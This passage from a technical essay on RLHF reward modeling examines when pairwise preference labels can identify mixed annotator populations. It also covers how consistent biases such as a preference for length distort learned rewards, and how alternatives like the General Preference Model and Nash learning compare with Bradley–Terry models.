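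The proof treats each pair separately and assumes nothing about how choices depend on reward. Adding the softmax rule can help. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that anonymous comparisons can determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models if there are at least five items. Counting the unknowns suggests why five are needed. With four items, the two sets of rewards have six independent gaps, and the mixing share is a seventh unknown, but there are only six pairs to compare. Five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs.

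This result establishes generic identifiability, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes from strict identifiability because it allows exceptions in a negligible part of the parameter space. The result also requires the exact choice probability for every pair, exactly two components and no lapses. Few preference datasets have many labels on all ten pairs among five responses to one prompt.

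Raheja and Pochhi therefore go too far when they say that pairwise labels can't identify a mixed population and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes a weaker claim, citing an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that pairwise labels can be insufficient "without additional structure". The two-component Bradley–Terry model provides such structure, but a developer who uses it has assumed that the population has two types and can't use the same labels to show that it does.

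### Data that can separate annotators

Annotator identifiers are the easiest addition, since most labelling companies already have them. In the three-group example, labels on AB, BC and CA form a cycle a third of the time if they come from three random people, but never if they come from one person. Identifiers also make it possible to see how annotators differ in noise. On 20 pairs with a gap of 1, an annotator with a *β* of 0.5 picks the better response about 12 times and one with a *β* of 3 about 19 times.

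*A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2017) uses listener identifiers to analyze judgments of electronic sounds. Each of 46 listeners heard 30 of the 66 possible pairs of 12 sounds and chose the sound in each pair that better suggested human movement. Thirty-seven listeners each gave answers that no single ranking could fit. The model gives each listener their own ranking, makes rankings closer to their group's consensus more likely, and treats contradictions as mistakes. Fitting it revealed groups of listeners who heard the sounds in similar ways. But no listener judged a pair twice, so separating mistakes from taste depends on assuming that each listener had one fixed ranking.

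Having the same annotator judge a pair more than once removes the need for that assumption on that pair. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between within-person and between-person agreement measures how much choice probabilities vary between annotators, whatever the shape of the noise. They suggest collecting repeats on a small subset of the data and letting some annotators abstain, which shows how many have no preference. In their simulations, only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three kinds of population. They did not test the method on real annotators.

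Rankings help even when they are anonymous, because each one records several choices by the same person. In the three-group example, only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB appear. If everyone gave the three responses equal rewards and followed the softmax rule, all six orders would be equally likely, and the probability that ten rankings would all be among those three would be about 0.1%.

Rankings can also reveal a mixture of *β* values. If outputs A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and half the annotators have a *β* of 0.5 and the other half a *β* of 3, B ranks above C in 84% of the rankings that put A first, but beats C in only 79% of direct comparisons. Under a single softmax rule, the two figures would be the same. They differ here because annotators who put A first are more likely to have the higher *β*. An annotator whose *β* varied from one ranking to the next would produce the same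 pattern, so a researcher would still need annotator identifiers to tell whether *β* varies between people or within them.

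## Consistent errors and the cost of a poor fit

Suppose an annotator always picks the longer of two responses. Their choices never form a cycle, they give the same answer when they judge a pair again, and adding a third response doesn't change how they order the first two. A researcher who ran transitivity and repeat-judgment tests would conclude that the annotator is almost free of noise, but a reward model trained on their labels would measure length.

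### Errors that look like preferences

A milder habit, such as a default towards longer responses, can also pass the tests. It acts like a bonus added to the responses' rewards, as in the information-cost models. If each response's bonus depends only on its own length, the choices still follow a Bradley–Terry model and satisfy the product rule exactly. Suppose a short response is worth 2, a medium one 1 and a long one 0, and length adds 0, 1.5 and 3 to their scores. If *β* is 1, the annotator picks medium over short 62% of the time, long over medium 62% and long over short 73%. The odds multiply as the rule requires (1.65 × 1.65 = 2.72), but the learned rewards rank the three responses in reverse order of their worth. Any other bias that depends only on the response itself, such as a preference for confident prose, also distorts the learned rewards without violating the product rule.

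People seem to favour longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies of several labelling pipelines in which annotators tended to pick the longer response, and notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. It also cites evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which response people prefer.

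It is less clear how much of this preference for length is error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough answers are naturally longer and that users sometimes ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two length corrections that made learned rewards less correlated with length, but also lowered accuracy on preference labels and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Accuracy on biased labels would fall even if the corrections were right, so this doesn't show that the preference for length is genuine. A more direct test would be to pad a response with repetition, which adds length without detail, and see whether annotators choose it more often.

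Model judges may have a stronger version of the same bias. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 test pairs. In 248 of these (59%), it picked the longer answer and people picked the concise one. This is only suggestive, because a judge that made random mistakes could produce the same imbalance if people preferred the shorter answer in most of the test pairs.

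### Errors that persist across decisions

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) model people who repeat their mistakes. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If we know the rewards and assume Boltzmann rationality, those four days don't change the prediction for the fifth, which is still route B.

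Laidlaw and Dragan apply the softmax rule to policies instead. A policy, *π*, gives the probability of each action in each situation, and

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi))$$

where *J(π)* is the total reward that the policy earns on average. The person keeps to one policy, and an observer uses Bayes' rule to work out which one it is.

Suppose there are only two possible policies, one that takes route A on 90% of days and one that takes route B on 90%. The policy favouring B earns more, so the observer initially gives it a probability of 88%. The observer then gives route A a 20% chance on the first day, 54% after seeing the person take it once and 90% after seeing them take it four days in a row. If each day were an independent softmax choice with a 20% chance of route A, the prediction would stay at 20%.

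They tested the Boltzmann policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model had to predict a player's next action from the game so far. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing in all three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, although it learned about each player only from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.

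The improvement may not come entirely from learning people's biases. In an earlier simulation, people walked back and forth around an obstacle. The new model predicted their moves better even when they chose a direction at random on each trip, because it learned that they never turned back halfway. Similarly, Laidlaw and Dragan trained AI partners for Overcooked, and those trained with the new model worked better with a simulated human than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Giving the partners a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference.

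A harder problem for preference labels is that the model requires a known reward. In Overcooked, everyone knows that the aim is to deliver soup. If an annotator keeps choosing long responses and we don't know what they value, the formula favours the explanation that long responses are better, because it gives policies that earn more reward a higher probability. The model can describe errors that are correlated across labels, but without a known reward it can't distinguish these from a shared preference.

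A modeller could write known biases into the model of the annotator. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that the modeller may leave out an important bias, and that learning biases from the data along with preferences requires assuming some limit on which errors people can make. Someone therefore has to decide how much of annotators' preference for longer outputs is legitimate before fitting the reward model.

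### When the right order is enough

Some mistakes in the noise model are harmless. In best-of-*N* sampling, a language model writes *N* responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. If the learned reward is an increasing function of the true reward, such as its cube, the system returns the same response as it would with the true reward.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only needs order consistency, which means ranking any two responses as the true reward does. Instead of assuming a logistic function, they allow any curve for an annotator's chance of being right, provided that chance is at least 50% and rises with the reward gap. The better response then wins most of the labels on every pair, so a flexible enough model that predicts unlimited labels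 as accurately as possible learns the right order, whatever the curve's shape.

The argument fails for an annotator with a consistent bias. The annotator in the length example chose the worse response 62% to 73% of the time, so a model that predicts their labels accurately ranks the worse response higher.

The formal guarantee is also hard to use. It requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of labels. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and at that rate a perfect predictor could match at most about 84% of labels if errors were independent. Even when a reward model matches 99% of labels, the proposition guarantees the right order for at most 60% of pairs. The real figure would probably be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

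With few comparisons, the wrong curve can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose annotators pick the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 81% when it is slightly more than 2. Response A is slightly more than 2 above C, and annotators compare the two directly. Response B is exactly 2 above C, but annotators compare B only with D, which lies halfway between B and C, and compare D with C. The Bradley–Terry model puts A 1.45 above C and B 1.99 above C, so it wrongly ranks B first. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives a similar warning about Elo, the chess rating system, which amounts to a running estimate of Bradley–Terry scores. Depending on who plays whom, Elo can fail to recover a consistent ranking even when one exists.

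Sun and colleagues report their experiments more fully in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers, which take one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log odds of a win serve as the reward. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards, and simulated annotators chose between responses by the softmax rule, with *β* between 0.5 and 10 and error rates from 5% to 38%. The study covered six language models and two datasets in over 12,000 runs, and scored each reward model by the true reward of the response it picked out of 500.

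The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifiers' generally better results, even on labels that followed the softmax rule, are good evidence that best-of-*N* sampling doesn't need the Bradley–Terry loss. But the simulated annotators all had logistic noise, so the experiments don't test how well a Bradley–Terry reward model works when the noise has some other shape.

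### When the size of the gap matters

Best-of-*N* sampling compares responses to a single prompt. A developer choosing between two language models has to average over many prompts, and the average depends on the size of the gaps.

Suppose annotators have *β* = 1 but choose at random 10% of the time, and the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model that does not account for these lapses. On two prompts, annotators compare each model's responses only with a baseline whose reward is 0. Model X fixes a serious error on one prompt and changes nothing on the other, while model Y makes a moderate improvement on both.

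| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, model X | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| True reward, model Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learned reward, model X | 2.90 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Learned reward, model Y | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The learned rewards put the responses to each prompt in the right order, so best-of-*N* sampling would always pick the best response. But the average learned reward is higher for model Y, even though model X is better. The lapses limit how often annotators choose the better response, so the learned rewards shrink the gap of 6 by more than half and the gap of 2 by only a sixth.

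Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that labels recording only which response is better cannot settle such trade-offs. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another makes small improvements on two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the medical correction matters far more. They prove that no training method can always find the best model from labels of this kind.

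Their theorem assumes that labels follow the preference order without mistakes. Under the softmax rule, the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the utility gap between two responses, and the Bradley–Terry model uses that frequency to recover the gap. Whitfill and Slocum reply that annotators would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling error and almost always prefer accurate medical advice, so the two improvements would look equally important. This is a serious objection to inferring importance from choice frequencies, because an annotator can easily notice a difference without caring much about it.

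Five annotators were therefore asked how much they would pay to get the better response, though they never actually paid. They made over 25,000 of these judgments, which took about 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Part of that advantage may come from units, since rewards learned from choices aren't in dollars.

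The Bradley–Terry model requires the *errors* in judging a pair to be logistic, but it allows any distribution of reward gaps across pairs. Whitfill and Slocum are therefore also wrong to claim that the amounts contradict the model because the amounts have a more peaked distribution than a logistic one. Testing the model's assumption would require many amounts for the same pair, to see how they spread around their average.

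Comparisons between responses to different prompts could supply some of the missing information. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on such comparisons chose better responses, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But their simulated annotators already had a common scale for all prompts. A person would have to invent such a scale to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer about tax.

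Gaps also matter in ordinary RLHF, which subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model. If *τ* is the weight of the penalty, the best policy for a prompt is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\tau\big)$$

where *π_ref(y)* is the probability that the reference model produces response *y*. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce the corrected response and the one with the serious error, and *τ* is 1. With the true gap of 6, the trained model produces the error 0.25% of the time. With the learned gap of 2.90, it does so 5.2% of the time, because it reproduces the annotators' lapses. Changing *τ* can't fully fix this. The gap of 2.90 needs a *τ* of 0.48 to have the right effect, while the gap of 1.68 needs 0.84.

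The penalty also creates trade-offs between prompts, because it limits how far the model can move overall. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, the total loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the examples. Larger learned gaps push training more strongly towards improving the model on one prompt while making it worse on another.

Finally, these errors can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Suppose the annotators with 10% lapses compare A with B and B with C, and both gaps are 2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those comparisons predicts that they would choose C over A 3.4% of the time, but the true figure is 6.6%. Habits that persist across an annotator's labels also make the ranking itself less certain. Suppose 40 annotators each compare two models 25 times, and one model wins 54% of the votes. Its lead is 2.5 standard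 errors if the votes are independent, but only 1.4 if votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1.

### Models without a single reward

Some researchers respond to the Bradley–Terry model's limits by dropping the single reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that models based on reward differences have a "decisive disadvantage" because they require preferences to be transitive. There is little direct evidence that individual annotators have cyclic preferences about responses, but labels pooled from people with different tastes can form cycles.

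The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describes each response with several numbers. In the simplest version, response *i* has two numbers, *a_i* and *b_i*, and

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

If every *b* is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with *a* as the reward. But if A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With enough numbers per response, the model can fit any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. It also processes each response only once. Models that read two responses together can represent cycles too, but they need 4,950 passes to compare every pair among 100 responses, and their predictions can depend on which response comes first.

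On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, the best version of the General Preference Model scored 82.3% with a small base model, compared with 74.9% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. With a larger base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Every variant beat the Bradley–Terry model with the small base model, but with the larger one, three of the 16 variants scored slightly below it, so the smaller gain depends on the design. The gains probably have little to do with cycles, because a single reward could in principle get all the benchmark's pairs right. The extra numbers may instead make the model easier to train or help it adjust to different prompts.

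The researchers then used both kinds of model to train language models, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the results with a fixed baseline on AlpacaEval. The General Preference Model gave a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. But it also led to longer responses, and its length-corrected win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. In the most extreme case, responses averaged 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969. The raw win rate rose from 38.6% to 41.5%, while the length-corrected one fell from 40.4% to 39.0%. A more flexible preference model therefore doesn't remove a bias towards length, and here it may have increased it.

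*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) changes the training goal as well. It first learns a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where *P(π ≻ π′)* is how often people prefer a response from *π* to one from *π′*. A policy that achieves this is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models. If A, B and C beat each other equally often in a cycle, the equilibrium is to produce each a third of the time. In the earlier example with a 60% majority for the ranking ABC and a 40% minority for BCA, B gets the highest Bradley–Terry reward, but the equilibrium is always to produce A, which beats both of the others.

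The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the language model against a mixture of itself and an earlier version. The researchers prove that it converges when the policy is a simple table of probabilities and the goal includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. They also tried a neural-network version on summarisation.

Nash learning avoids fitting one reward to cyclic labels, but it doesn't solve the problem of trade-offs across prompts. It counts every win equally, however much the improvement matters. In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, the model with two small improvements would still win on two prompts out of three.

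### When extra flexibility fits noise

A model that can represent cycles can also fit cycles that are only noise. Labels on three equally good responses form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such a cycle correctly gives the three responses equal rewards, while a more flexible model can learn a strong cyclic preference that doesn't exist.

Tang and colleagues measured this trade-off on eight datasets, seven from games and sports and one from Arena votes. They rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight. They then predicted each result from earlier ones in three ways, using Elo, the past win rate of each pair, and a rating system that gives each competitor several numbers. The table shows the average prediction loss on four of the datasets. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

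| Dataset | Games per competitor | Elo | Several numbers each | Past win rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju (a board game) | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Arena votes | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success to sparse data, because a flexible system makes large errors until it has processed enough games. This explanation fits the results for renju, tennis and Hearthstone, but it fits Arena less well. Each language model in Arena had far more votes than any Hearthstone competitor had games, yet the flexible systems still did slightly worse than Elo. A more likely explanation for Arena is that votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model too little for the extra flexibility to help much.

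Preference datasets for reward models are much sparser, since annotators typically compare each response only once. A reward model can still learn from similar responses, so these results don't transfer directly. They do suggest that a developer should adopt a more flexible model only if it predicts held-out labels better. But if annotators favour longer responses, the held-out labels will contain the same bias, and a model that has learned it will look more accurate than one that hasn't.
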